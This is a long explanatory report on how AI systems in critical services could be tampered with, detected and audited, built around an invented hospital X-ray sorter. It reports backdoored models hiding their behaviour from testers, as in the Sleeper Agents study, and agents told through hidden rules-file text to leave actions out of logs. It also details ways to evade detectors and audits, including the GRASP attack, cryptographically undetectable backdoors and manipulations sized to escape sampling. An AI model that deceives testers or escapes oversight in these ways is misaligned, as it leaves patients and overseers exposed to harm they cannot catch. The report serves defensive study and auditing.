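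A change to the model should leave a version number and a record of what was changed. Hospital staff can see that a file is new if the model runs on the hospital's own computers, but if it runs on the supplier's computers, they may see only that the sorter still works.

### Operating instructions

Someone could change the sorter's behaviour without touching the model. Suppose the sorter pages a doctor at night when a film scores above 80 out of 100. An IT administrator, or a technician from the supplier's support desk, could raise that threshold to 95 in a minute. The sorter would then page nobody for films that score between 80 and 95, and an expert who examined the model's weights would find nothing wrong with them.

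Such a change lasts until somebody resets it, which is also quick. It can leave the clearest trace of all, because anyone can read a number in a settings file, and a good log shows who changed it and when. The log is much less useful if the administrator who changed the setting can also edit the log.

Language models have a system prompt, a standing text that the operator puts ahead of every conversation. People can usually read this too, but not always all of it. Reese and colleagues describe an attack on AI programming assistants through shared files of coding rules. Invisible characters hide extra instructions, so a programmer who opens the file sees nothing unusual. The instructions then influence all the code the assistant writes for that project, and can include an order to leave its actions out of the log.

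### Material the system reads in use

Prompt injection is open to the most people, because anyone who can send a document to a system can try it. The effect can outlast the document if the system stores what it reads. Some AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) keep a memory of past work or look things up in a reference library. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted false records in an agent's memory by interacting with it, without permission to write to the memory directly. Such records can mislead the agent in many later tasks, until someone finds and deletes them.

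Prompt injection wouldn't work on the X-ray sorter, but someone could alter a film so that the model misreads it, even if nobody has tampered with the model itself. Kiribuchi and colleagues classify this as evasion. In most of the experiments they cite, the attacker needs either a very large number of trial inputs or knowledge of the model's internals. A film could also contain the trigger for a backdoor that somebody planted during training, and that trigger can be a physical object.

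CEA-List's *SHM*, an announcement by a French research institute, describes an experiment on monitoring systems that look for defects in structures such as rails and bridges. Sensors pick up vibrations and other waves travelling through the material, and a model uses them to estimate the location and size of any defect. The researchers fitted sensors to a metal plate and trained a model on their signals. They poisoned the training so that an object on the plate would act as the trigger.

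Without the trigger, the model worked normally. With the trigger object in place, the attack succeeded in more than 80% of cases, and the model could then treat a serious defect as harmless. When the researchers added the trigger digitally instead, the success rate exceeded 90%. The physical attack is harder because the object and the defect both change the signals and affect each other.

CEA-List calls this the first experiment of its kind in the world. It presented preliminary results in September 2025. When it announced the figures, it was still preparing a full paper and did not give the number of trials. A plate in a laboratory is also much simpler than a bridge with traffic and changing weather, and the researchers controlled both the training and the plate. A real attacker would need access to the training data and later to the structure. An outsider would find it hard to get both,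 but a maintenance company that supplies the data and visits the bridge would already have them.

Hospital radiographers (the staff who take X-rays) routinely place small metal letters in the picture to mark left and right. An unusual marker would remain visible on the stored film, but nobody would have much reason to suspect it.

### From the laboratory to a working product

An outsider who wants to harm patients through training data has to get that data accepted, have its effect survive all later training, and make the wrong output reach a decision that matters. None of the three experiments here covers all of these steps, and in each one the researchers inserted the poisoned data themselves.

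Some evidence suggests that outsiders could get data accepted. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one widely used training collection. That is more than a thousand times the share of the largest model's training text that the 250 documents made up. But the estimate is an upper limit, and a developer might filter out some of the altered text.

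The evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is mixed. One earlier study that Souly and colleagues discuss suggests that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish can survive post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another found that backdoors persist better in larger models, but its researchers had not planted them during initial training. None of the three experiments traced a wrong output through to a consequential decision, such as one about treating a patient or closing a bridge. Whether a wrong output gets that far depends on the service's own checks.

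For a buyer, the results mean that neither a huge training set nor a good benchmark score guarantees safety. They do not show that 250 web pages could make a hospital's software miss collapsed lungs. That would require a specific, harmful behaviour in a different kind of model, after training that the attacker can't see.

### People who already have access

These obstacles are much lower for insiders. Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider must get data accepted, the data's effect must survive, and that effect must reach a decision. If each step independently has a one-in-five chance, one attempt in 125 succeeds on average. An engineer at the supplier who can alter the final version needs only the last step, so one attempt in five succeeds.

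Reese and colleagues take insiders as seriously as outside attackers, because insiders hold valid passwords and know the systems. Most of the cases the researchers list are thefts of code or trade secrets, with one reported case of sabotage. The thefts are only indirect evidence that insiders could alter a system, since someone allowed to copy a file may not be allowed to change it, but they do show that employers misjudge whom they can trust.

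Technical controls help against some insiders. Reese and colleagues point to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models in short-lived computing environments and gives each member of staff only the access their job requires. Each refresh erases whatever an administrator changed on a running machine, but it doesn't remove an engineer's tampering with the approved version, because the refresh restores that version.

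The supplier itself has the easiest access because it can change the model through an ordinary release, which involves no break-in for a security team to detect. It also decides what the logs record and who can read them. A hospital can reduce its dependence on the supplier by requiring notice of every update and by having someone outside the supplier keep copies of old versions and logs. The hospital's own staff need the same scrutiny, since they control the settings and write the reports that become training labels.

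The completed access table for the invented network might look like this. It lists what people could do, whether or not they have a reason to.

| Stage | Who has access | What they could change | How long it lasts | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training films and labels | Contributors to the public collection, staff at the partner hospitals, the supplier's engineers | Which films the sorter learns to treat as urgent, with or without a trigger | Until later training weakens it or the supplier starts again with clean films | The altered films, if the supplier kept its exact training set |
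| Downloaded image model | Its publisher, the hosting platform's staff, anyone who breaks into either | Any of the weights | Possibly through all later training | The original file; its fingerprint reveals only changes after publication |
| Adaptation to the network's machines | The supplier's engineers, contractors, network staff who choose the films | Rankings in this network alone | Until the next adaptation, possibly longer | A small set of films, and the weights before and after |
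| Quarterly update | The supplier's release staff; radiologists, through the reports that become labels | The whole model, possibly for every customer; through the reports, only what the next version learns | Until the next update, or longer if wrong verdicts become labels | A version number, old copies if anyone kept them, and the supplier's own log |
| Settings file | The network's IT staff, the supplier's support technicians | The score at which the sorter pages a doctor | Until someone resets it | The file and its change log, unless the same person can edit the log |
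| New films | Radiographers, anyone who can alter images on the hospital's computers | The score of one film, directly or by setting off an existing backdoor | One film at a time | The stored film |

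## Testing for tampering and reading the result

The access table shows who could have altered the X-ray sorter. To find out whether anyone did, the hospital network or its supplier has to test the model. Counting the sorter's mistakes on films that radiologists have already judged shows how well it handles ordinary films, but it's a poor way to find a backdoor.

### What a clean run of tests proves

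Suppose the network tries the sorter on 3,000 urgent films and it ranks all of them as urgent. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the sample may not include a rare case that the sorter gets wrong. If the sorter fails on a share p of urgent films, the chance of seeing no failure in n films is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n tests without a failure, the network can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 films the limit is about one in 1,000, or five of the network's 5,000 urgent films a year.

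The limit holds only for films like those in the test, and a film with a trigger differs from them in a way the tester doesn't know. If the trigger appears by chance in a share q of ordinary films, the probability that at least one of n test films contains it is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q at one in a million and 100,000 test films, that is about 9.5%. To reach 95%, the network would need about three million films, or six years' worth. Even then, the tester might see a single misplaced film and attribute it to ordinary error.

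A careful attacker would choose a trigger that never occurs in ordinary films. Then q is zero, and no number of ordinary films will reveal the backdoor. This is how the tampered X-ray model of Nwadike and colleagues could score as well as the clean one. The attacker also decides when to use the trigger, so it can be common in an attack even if it is rare in the test.

Trying out possible triggers is also impractical. A block of three by three pixels, each black or white, has 512 patterns and fits in almost a million places on a film of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, which makes about 510 million combinations to try on each film. With 256 shades of grey instead of two, the block has more than a billion trillion patterns, even before counting positions. Testers therefore need methods that look inside the model or calculate what a trigger would have to look like.

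### The blind tests at NIST

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set up TrojAI to develop such methods. The agency assumed that an organisation receives a finished model from someone else and can't see how they trained it. Reese and colleagues report that the programme's test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor. The models classified images or text, detected malicious software, or steered a simulated agent through a maze or past obstacles. The largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

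In a typical round, NIST gave the research teams one set of labelled models to practise on and kept two other sets to itself. The teams submitted their detection software, and NIST ran it on machines without an internet connection. Without human help, the software had to return a probability that each model contained a backdoor. NIST used the second withheld set to check whether a team had merely tuned its software to the first through repeated submissions.

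At first NIST judged the software mainly by cross entropy, a score that heavily penalises confident wrong answers. The teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid those penalties, so the programme later made the AUC its main score. As in the chest X-ray experiment, the AUC runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Here it is the chance that the software gives a higher probability of tampering to a randomly chosen tampered model than to a randomly chosen clean one.

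False alarms were a major problem throughout, because a badly trained model can look like a tampered one. NIST therefore tried to use only accurate models that were hard to fool with specially altered inputs. That made the test fairer, but may also have made it easier than testing the models a hospital can buy.

### Weight analysis

One of the two main methods, weight analysis, examines only the model's weights, without running the model. The tester collects many models of the same kind, some labelled as clean and others as having backdoors. For each layer, a program calculates figures such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. It also measures how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. A second program learns from the labelled models which combinations of figures are associated with a backdoor. The tester then calculates the same figures for the suspect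 model and obtains a probability that it has a backdoor.

A team from the University of California, San Diego, found a simpler sign of tampering in some image models. If a trigger makes the model label every picture "stop sign", for example, the weights leading to "stop sign" in the last layer tend to add up to an unusually large sum. This large sum allows the model to label pictures of anything else as stop signs once they carry the trigger.

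Weight analysis is usually fast, but its results ranged from excellent to poor. One team's software reached an AUC of 0.99 on models that detect malicious PDF files and 0.95 on models that answer questions about a text, but only 0.75 on models that locate objects in images and 0.72 on models that recognise hostile network traffic. In a comparison that held the task and trigger type fixed, detection was less accurate on larger models. A backdoor in a larger model can be spread over more weights, so each weight needs to change less.

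For the hospital network, the bigger obstacle is collecting labelled models. Nobody sells a hundred X-ray sorters with known backdoors, so the network or a testing firm would have to train them. The task is much easier if the tester also has the model the supplier started from, because subtracting its weights leaves only what later training changed. That is another reason for the supplier to keep the original file, though the subtraction can't reveal a backdoor that was already in it.

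### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion, the other main method, works backwards from the wrong answer to the trigger. For the X-ray sorter, the tester would put the same faint, random patch on a set of clean urgent films. A program would then use the model's weights to calculate how to change each pixel of the patch to push the model's answer towards "not urgent". It would change the patch slightly in that direction and repeat the process many times, keeping the patch as small as possible.

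Making a clean model classify an urgent film as harmless usually takes a large patch. If a tiny patch has this effect on nearly every film, the tester has reason to suspect a backdoor. The tester has to repeat the search for other pairs of classes, because they don't know which answer the attacker wanted.

The best trigger-inversion software reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93 in the first four rounds of image classification, and 0.92 to 0.95 in the rounds with smaller text models. It scored 0.93 on the object-locating models, where weight analysis scored 0.75. But on hostile network traffic it scored 0.71, no better than weight analysis. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach of the programme, especially as the models grew.

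It also needs far more computing. In one round, existing programs would have taken an average of 50 hours per model, while NIST allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early. The extra computing produces a candidate trigger that anyone can stamp on a film and try, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability.

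The method relies on the trigger being small and looking much the same each time. That condition fails if the trigger is a topic, such as computer science, or a natural feature, such as a red car in the picture. Attackers can also design a backdoor to evade the search. Researchers in the programme built an attack called GRASP, which shapes the model so that the step-by-step calculation no longer leads to the trigger, while the backdoor works as well as before.

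### Perfect scores on language models

The results seem most encouraging for language models, where two teams reached an AUC of 1.00 in the 2024 round. The Purdue team's program, BAIT, searches for the sentence that the attacker wants the model to produce, rather than for the trigger. A model that has memorized such a sentence tends to assign high probability to the rest of it once given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as a possible beginning and checks whether the model keeps completing the same text with unusually high probability.

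But NIST's withheld set for that round had only 12 models. If half of them were tampered with and BAIT missed none, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. (The rule of three would give 50%, but the exact formula is better with only six cases.) The Purdue team also tested BAIT on 125 language models, most of which they had made themselves, and got an average AUC of 0.98.

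That is stronger evidence, but only for backdoors that produce a fixed sentence. A backdoor that makes a model recommend slightly too high a dose, worded differently each time, would leave BAIT much less to detect. Reese and colleagues still call large language models an unsolved security problem, and the perfect scores don't contradict that because the tests were so narrow.

### Detectors meet unfamiliar models

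A detection rate measured on one kind of model may not hold for another. NIST ran the detection software from each of three image classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's software from the earliest round did well on that round's models, transferred a little to the next round's and did poorly on the last round's. The team's later versions did better on older models, so transfer can improve as a team gains practice.

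All these models did the same basic job, and moving a method from images to text took the teams substantial new work. The clearest exception was a detector for simulated agents, which moved from one maze environment to a randomised version without adjustment, and its score fell only from 99% to 98%. A supplier's claim that its scanner "catches 95% of backdoors" therefore means little to a hospital unless the supplier tested it on medical image models similar in size and design to the hospital's own.

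Trigger inversion can also find false shortcuts that a model picked up in training. If the sorter had picked up the shortcut about portable machines, for example, the search might find a small patch that looks like the label those machines print. Such natural triggers caused many false alarms in one of the image rounds.

The Purdue team wrote a program called Ex-Ray to tell natural patches from planted ones. It first finds the internal features that separate two classes in clean pictures. It then classifies a suspicious patch as natural if the patch acts mainly through those features, and as planted if it acts through others. Adding this step improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41% and of another by 2 to 15%.

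The distinction matters for assigning blame, but it matters less for the patients, because attackers can exploit natural triggers too. An alarm about such a patch can reveal a fault that the supplier should fix, even if there was no tampering.

### Looking for doctored films

A supplier that still has its training images can search them for poisoned ones. Tamang (2026) tested this in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* on a public set of 4,708 chest X-rays used to detect pneumonia. Tamang put a small white square on 1%, 5% or 10% of the images and changed their labels, then trained five models at each level. Even at 1%, the backdoor worked in 98.9% of attempts. Accuracy on ordinary images was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% for models trained on clean data.

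Tamang used two known detection methods that record how the network responds internally to each training image. One finds the direction in which the responses within a class vary most and ranks images by how far out they lie along it. The other splits each class into two groups and flags the smaller group if it makes up at most 35% of the class. He averaged the two results into a single score.

On the chest X-rays, the combined score had an AUC of at least 0.996 at every level of poisoning, and the grouping method alone caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned images on average. In five runs on clean X-rays, it raised no false alarms.

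The same methods failed on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos of animals and vehicles, when Tamang poisoned 10% of it. The grouping method flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs. The ranking method had an AUC of 0.545, little better than guessing. The backdoor worked 97.2% of the time.

Tamang has a plausible explanation for the grouping method's failure. Doctored photos moved into the target class made up half of it, and the 35% rule does not flag a group that large. On the chest X-rays, doctored images made up only 28% of the target class. If he is right, the rule would also fail on the X-rays once about 14% of them were poisoned. He has no explanation for the ranking method's failure, or for why the grouping method flagged 3 to 3.5% of clean photos in two of five runs and none in the other three.

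The study is a single-author preprint that tested one simple trigger on images of 28 by 28 pixels, far smaller than a real X-ray. Tamang did not try attacks designed to escape detection. A supplier could still use the method as an easy check on its own data, but the hospital network can't run it because it has only the finished model.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better software won't detect all tampering. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that some backdoors can't be detected by any practical test. The attacker in the paper is whoever trains the model, such as a company hired by a hospital. The theorem has two parts, which rest on different assumptions.

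The first part concerns tests that feed in inputs and look only at the outputs. The attack relies on digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. The attacker takes any finished model and adds a component that checks each input for a valid signature. If the component finds one, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it gives its normal one. The attacker can hide a signature in tiny changes to any input.

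A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the tampered model differs from the original. Cryptographers believe that nobody can do this in a realistic amount of time. If they are right, running the model on test films can't reveal the tampering, however cleverly the tester chooses them. Someone who inspects the model's internals might still find the component that checks signatures.

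The second part rules out even tests that inspect the model's internals, but only for some simple kinds of model. In one kind, called random Fourier features, training begins by drawing random numbers that never change afterwards. The attacker draws numbers with a hidden pattern and follows the rest of the procedure honestly. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe is intractable. Having all the weights and training data would therefore not help a tester detect the tampering.

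Later researchers have extended the result and found ways around it. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends it to deeper networks that the supplier has scrambled cryptographically, for instance to protect trade secrets. The type of scrambling this relies on is still far too slow for everyday use.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) showed that users can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the correct answers follow a nearly linear rule. To get the answer for an input x, the user generates random noise r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. For a linear rule this gives the right result, and the noise destroys any trigger in x. But reading an X-ray isn't a linear problem. The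 paper's other methods also need the correct answers to have a simple mathematical structure, so the hospital network can't rely on them.

Some real backdoors can still be detected. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that undetectable backdoors can exist, but an attacker has to build one deliberately and must control how the model is made. Someone who slips doctored films into a public collection doesn't have that control, and TrojAI's detectors found many backdoors that came from poisoned data. The theorem also covers only tests of the model, so investigators can still find a suspicious login, a bribed engineer or a pattern among the patients who were harmed. But the network can't get a test certificate that rules out tampering by the supplier itself.

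There is a narrower limit that involves no cryptography. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied a simplified mathematical model of very wide networks. He compared how far poisoned examples shift the model's answer with the trace they leave in its curvature, which measures how its error bends as the input changes. In one standard case, the relation is:

trace = (r² / ℓ⁴) × (shift in the answer)²

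Here r is the distance between an input with the trigger and the poisoned examples, and ℓ is the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. If r is already small and shrinks to a tenth of its value, the trace falls to a hundredth of its value while the shift hardly changes. The attack still works, but a test that relies on this trace finds nothing.

In Granziol's experiments with real networks trained on small photos, the attack likewise began to work before the trace became visible. This result applies to tests of curvature, and other tests might give different results. Training the model to react less sharply to changes in its input weakened the poison but also made the model somewhat less accurate.

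### What an alarm means

Suppose that one model in 1,000 has been tampered with, and that a test catches 90% of tampered models and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones. The one in 1,000 is invented, since nobody knows the true figure. Among 100,000 models the results would be:

| | Alarm | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered with | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
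| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,085 alarms, only 90 are correct, so an alarm means a 1.8% chance of tampering. Many people would guess 90%, because they confuse how often the test catches a tampered model with how often an alarm is correct. If the test raises no alarm, the chance of tampering is 10 in 94,915, or about one in 9,500.

In NIST's test sets, where about half the models had a backdoor, 95% of the same test's alarms would have been correct. Only the share of tampered models would differ between the two cases. A hospital therefore can't expect its own alarms to be as reliable as a detector's alarms in such a trial.

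The example also assumes a more accurate test than the best ones in TrojAI's early image rounds, which reached an AUC of 0.93. If the scores of clean and tampered models each follow a bell curve of the same width, catching 90% of tampered models with 5% false alarms corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98. At an AUC of 0.93, a test with the same false alarm rate would catch about 67%.

A second test helps if its errors have different causes from the first test's. With the same error rates and fully independent errors, a second alarm raises the estimated chance of tampering from 1.8% to about 24%, and a third raises it to about 85%. If both tests react to the same natural trigger, the second alarm adds almost no evidence.

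A clear result is also limited, because the 90% detection rate applies only to the kinds of backdoor the test was tried on. The test may catch only 5% of models with an unfamiliar kind, the same share that it flags among clean models. A clear result would then be no evidence that a model is free of that kind of backdoor.

### What to do after each result

A 1.8% chance of tampering is too low for the network to accuse its supplier. But it is about 18 times the chance before the test, and ignoring that increase would defeat the purpose of testing. The sensible first steps take little effort and are easy to reverse. The network saves a copy of the model, its settings and its logs, and postpones any update that would overwrite them. Until it knows more, radiologists glance at every film on arrival, so that the service depends less on the ranking.

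If trigger inversion produced a patch, staff can then stamp it on new urgent films and see whether the sorter ranks them low. They can also try it on a model someone else trained on different data. If that model fails too, the weakness is probably natural, or at least common to this type of model. If only the supplier's model fails, tampering becomes more likely, and the supplier should open its training films and earlier versions to an outside investigator. If the patch reliably hides urgent films, the supplier has to fix the weakness, whatever the investigator concludes about its origin.

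If the investigator confirms a backdoor, replacing the model is safer than repairing it. TrojAI also tested repair methods, and Reese and colleagues conclude that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. On image classifiers, the best method left the trigger working in about 7% of cases.

Language models did much worse. In NIST's results from the end of 2024, the top-ranked method left the planted behaviour working in 66% of attempts. Another method cut this to about 41%, but the repaired models scored 25% on a general knowledge test with four options per question, the score expected from guessing.

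Further training can make a backdoor harder to find. In the 2024 experiment *Sleeper Agents*, researchers planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. The backdoors survived, and some models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour from the testers. The replacement model should therefore be a version that predates the tampering, or one newly trained on checked data. Other customers with the same model also need to know about the tampering.

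If the test finds no tampering, the network can keep using the sorter, but it should record the fingerprint of the model file tested, the kinds of trigger the test can find, and the test's catch rate and false-alarm rate on comparable models. The result applies only until the model is next updated. It is also no reason to drop the radiologists' independent checks or audits during use, which can catch wrong rankings whatever their cause.

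A supplier that runs the sorter on its own computers may refuse access to the weights, which rules out weight analysis and ordinary trigger inversion. If this leaves no test result, the network should record the model as untested. In the example, the chance that it was tampered with stays at one in 1,000, about nine times the chance after a clear result.

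## Estimating how long manipulation would last and what it would cost

Tests before deployment can miss a manipulation, so the hospital network also has to estimate the damage if a tampered sorter goes into service. Once a manipulation has begun, its cost is:

harm = r × T + R

Here r is the harm per day while the manipulation runs (w × a × h in the earlier formula), T is the time until it is detected, and R is the harm during recovery, from detection until the service works normally again.

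Suppose a manipulation delays 4% of the network's urgent films, or 200 a year, and the delay harms a tenth of those patients. It would harm 20 people a year, or 30 in total if nobody notices for 18 months. Now suppose the sorter fails completely and puts every urgent film at the bottom of the queue. Staff would probably notice within a day, after about 14 urgent films had waited too long and one or two people had been harmed. Over 18 months, the hidden manipulation would do about 20 times as much damage as the complete failure, even though the failure looks much more alarming.

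The weakest number here is the share of patients harmed, one in ten, which is invented. A real network could estimate it by checking what happened to past patients whose urgent films were accidentally delayed for just as long. If the true share is one in twenty, all the figures halve, but the quiet manipulation is still about 20 times worse.

Harm during recovery adds to both totals. Suppose the network needs 30 days to get a clean sorter, and radiologists meanwhile read films in order of arrival, with a four-hour backlog. About 410 urgent films would arrive in those 30 days. If the wait harms one patient in a hundred, about four more people would be harmed. Recovery would then account for most of the harm from the complete failure, but only about an eighth of the harm from the quiet manipulation.

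The network would also have to look for patients who still need treatment, because a radiologist who saw a low score may have overlooked an illness. After 18 months, this means rechecking 750,000 films. If nobody knows when the manipulation began, the search has to go back to the last verified version of the sorter.

The formula assumes that r stays constant, which may be too optimistic. A manipulator could start with a few films and slowly add more, or the sorter's wrong rankings could become training data for the next version. Suppose the rate of harm starts at zero and rises steadily, reaching 20 people a year after 18 months. The total by then is 15 people. If the rate keeps rising at the same pace, the total after three years is 60, so doubling the time quadruples the harm.

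### How auditing limits the time

A single wrong ranking is weak evidence of manipulation, because an unmanipulated sorter makes mistakes too. Suppose the sorter normally misses 5% of urgent films, and manipulation raises this to 9%. The network has to review enough urgent films to tell a 9% miss rate from a 5% one.

Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of films:

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

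Here p₀ is the normal miss rate and p₁ is the miss rate under manipulation. The constant 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% of tests on an honest sorter, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the manipulation. With p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.09, the test needs about 225 urgent films. Among those, an honest sorter would miss 11 on average and the manipulated one 20. The network would raise the alarm at about 17 misses.

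How long it takes to collect 225 films depends on the share of urgent films the network reviews. The table also shows a smaller manipulation, which raises the miss rate by two points and harms ten people a year.

| Share of urgent films reviewed | Time to expose a four-point rise | People harmed by then | Time to expose a two-point rise | People harmed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 months | 18 | 39 months | 33 |
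| 10% | 5 months | 9 | 20 months | 16 |
| 50% | 33 days | 2 | 4 months | 3 |

These times are slightly too short because one manipulation in five gets past the first batch of films. Counting the extra batches makes the average delay about a quarter longer.

To review half of the urgent films, the network has to review about half of all films, because nobody knows in advance which ones are urgent. A sound audit needs a random sample of all films, read by someone who can't see the score. Reviewing only films that a radiologist has already called urgent would take less work, but it could miss urgent films that radiologists passed over because they agreed too readily with a low score. At one minute per film, reviewing 5% of all films means 68 a day, or a little over an hour's work, and reviewing half means 685 a day, or more than 11 hours.

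Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A network that reviews half its urgent films completes about 11 batches a year, which gives it a 43% chance of at least one false alarm a year even if no one has manipulated the sorter. It can check each alarm with a second batch, which takes another 33 days. An alarm alone doesn't show that the sorter was manipulated, because new X-ray machines could also raise the miss rate. The network should still take the same precautions as after an alarm from a tampering test.

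The network can sometimes speed up detection without reviewing more films by breaking down its results by hospital. Suppose all 200 delayed films come from one hospital that has 500 urgent films a year. The miss rate there rises from 5% to 45%, and if the network raises the alarm at two misses, six reviewed urgent films from that hospital are enough. At a review rate of 5%, detection takes about three months instead of 11. But each further breakdown (by age, ward or type of machine) adds false alarms, and a manipulator may pick a group that nobody thinks of counting separately.

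### Why smaller manipulations can do more harm

Reducing the manipulation from four points to two cuts the harm per day in half. But the number of films the network needs rises from 225 to about 820, because the formula squares the difference between the miss rates. The manipulation therefore lasts more than three and a half times as long, and the total harm nearly doubles.

This works for the manipulator only while the sorter stays in use. If the network reviews 5% of urgent films and replaces the sorter after two years, the smaller manipulation harms 20 people instead of 33, hardly more than the 18 harmed by the larger one.

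A manipulator who knows the audit rate and the replacement date would choose a manipulation just small enough to last until the sorter is replaced. With a sorter that stays in use for five years and a 5% audit, the manipulator would choose a rise of about 1.6 points, harming a total of roughly 40 people. If the network reviews half of its urgent films, the most harmful choice is a rise of about half a point, which harms 12 people. Ten times as much auditing therefore cuts the number of people harmed in the worst case by about 70%. This is a large reduction, but much smaller than the one in the table, which assumes that the manipulator doesn't respond to the audit.

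A 5% audit covers only about 62 urgent films between quarterly updates, so no single version reaches 225 audited films. The network can pool results from several versions, but if only the latest one contains the manipulation, the results from the clean versions dilute the evidence.

### Faults that wait for an emergency

An X-ray sorter makes decisions all day, so the network can count its errors. Other systems in critical services do nothing for years and then have to work at once, such as a valve that shuts off the gas after a leak. Engineers in functional safety, the field that deals with such protective equipment, use a simple formula for faults that stay hidden until someone tests the equipment:

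average probability of failure on demand = fault rate × test interval / 2

Suppose the valve develops a hidden fault once every 50 years on average, a rate of 0.02 a year, and technicians test it once a year. A fault can begin at any time between two tests, so on average it lasts half a year before the next test reveals it. The probability that the valve fails when the plant needs it is therefore 0.02 × 1 / 2, or one in 100. Testing every three months lowers this to one in 400. The formula is an approximation that works when faults are rare compared with tests.

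If a leak occurs once in ten years, a leak and a broken valve should coincide about once in 1,000 years, assuming that leaks and valve faults are independent. But an adversary can disable the valve one day and cause a leak the next, so the plant's risk then depends on how likely such an attack is. If the chance is one in 200 a year, the risk from attacks alone is five times what the engineers calculated, and testing the valve every month would hardly reduce it.

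Dividing by two also fails because it assumes that faults begin at random times. Someone who knows the test dates can start the day after a test and have the whole interval until the next one. They can also restore the valve before each test, so that no test ever finds a fault. Random test dates make this riskier for them. If technicians test at unpredictable times, on average once a year, they have about an 8% chance of catching a manipulation that lasts 30 days.

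A second valve helps much less than the formula implies if the same tampered software controls both, because an attacker who disables one also disables the other. For valves that technicians test together once a year, the formula gives a probability of about one in 7,500 that both fail when needed, but it assumes that their faults are independent.

All these calculations also assume that the test reveals any fault. A backdoor that stays dormant during the test violates that assumption, and testing more often doesn't help.

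### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold diesel cars from the model years 2009 to 2015 with software that turned the full emissions controls on only when it detected an emissions test, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, at up to 40 times the legal standard.

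No AI was involved, but in other respects this was a hidden manipulation by the supplier. It worked like a backdoor in reverse, because the test triggered good behaviour instead of bad. Regulators could have tested every car every week with the official procedure and found nothing.

Outsiders exposed Volkswagen's deception by measuring the cars' emissions in use. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that researchers at West Virginia University raised questions about these emissions in 2014. According to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, from California's air regulator, CARB, the EPA and CARB then investigated, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015 after they demanded an explanation. The EPA issued its public notice on 18 September.

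About five years passed between the first affected model year and the researchers' warning, and roughly another year passed before Volkswagen's admission. The daily harm probably grew throughout, because Volkswagen kept selling affected cars while the old ones stayed on the road. The company could have stopped at any time but didn't, so when a supplier does the manipulating, time to detection has to be measured up to the point when someone outside the supplier finds out.

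### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It attacked conventional industrial controllers and involved no AI model. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes its purpose as reprogramming these controllers and hiding the changes from the equipment's operators.

*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, analyses the oldest known version of Stuxnet, which targeted the valves that control the flow of uranium gas through the centrifuges. The program waited for the plant to run steadily, which could take about 30 days. It then recorded normal sensor readings and closed the valves on most centrifuges in the groups it had selected. During the attack it replayed the recorded readings, so the operators' screens showed normal operation. SecurityWeek's *Stuxnet Version 0.5 Targeted Crucial Valves that Feed Uranium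 Hexafluoride Gas* adds that the program blocked any attempt to change the valve settings during the attack.

To detect the manipulation sooner, operators would have needed a gauge that didn't depend on the controller. Watching the screens more often would not have helped, because the readings passed through the compromised system. The X-ray network has the same problem if it judges the sorter by the sorter's own count of urgent films.

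The earliest dates are uncertain. The attackers registered a control server for this version of Stuxnet in November 2005, and somebody submitted a copy to a public malware scanning service in November 2007. Symantec, the security company that published both analyses, dates the discovery of Stuxnet to July 2010, but that was a later version. The public learned what the older version was in February 2013, when ABC News' *Cyber Superweapon Stuxnet Even Older Than Thought* (2013) reported Symantec's findings, more than five years after the scanning service received its copy.

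That doesn't mean five years of damage. The old version was programmed to stop spreading in July 2009, and McDonald and colleagues say it's unclear whether it succeeded. Because later versions attacked the speed of the centrifuges instead, they suspect the old version didn't fully achieve its purpose.

### The Medicare portal

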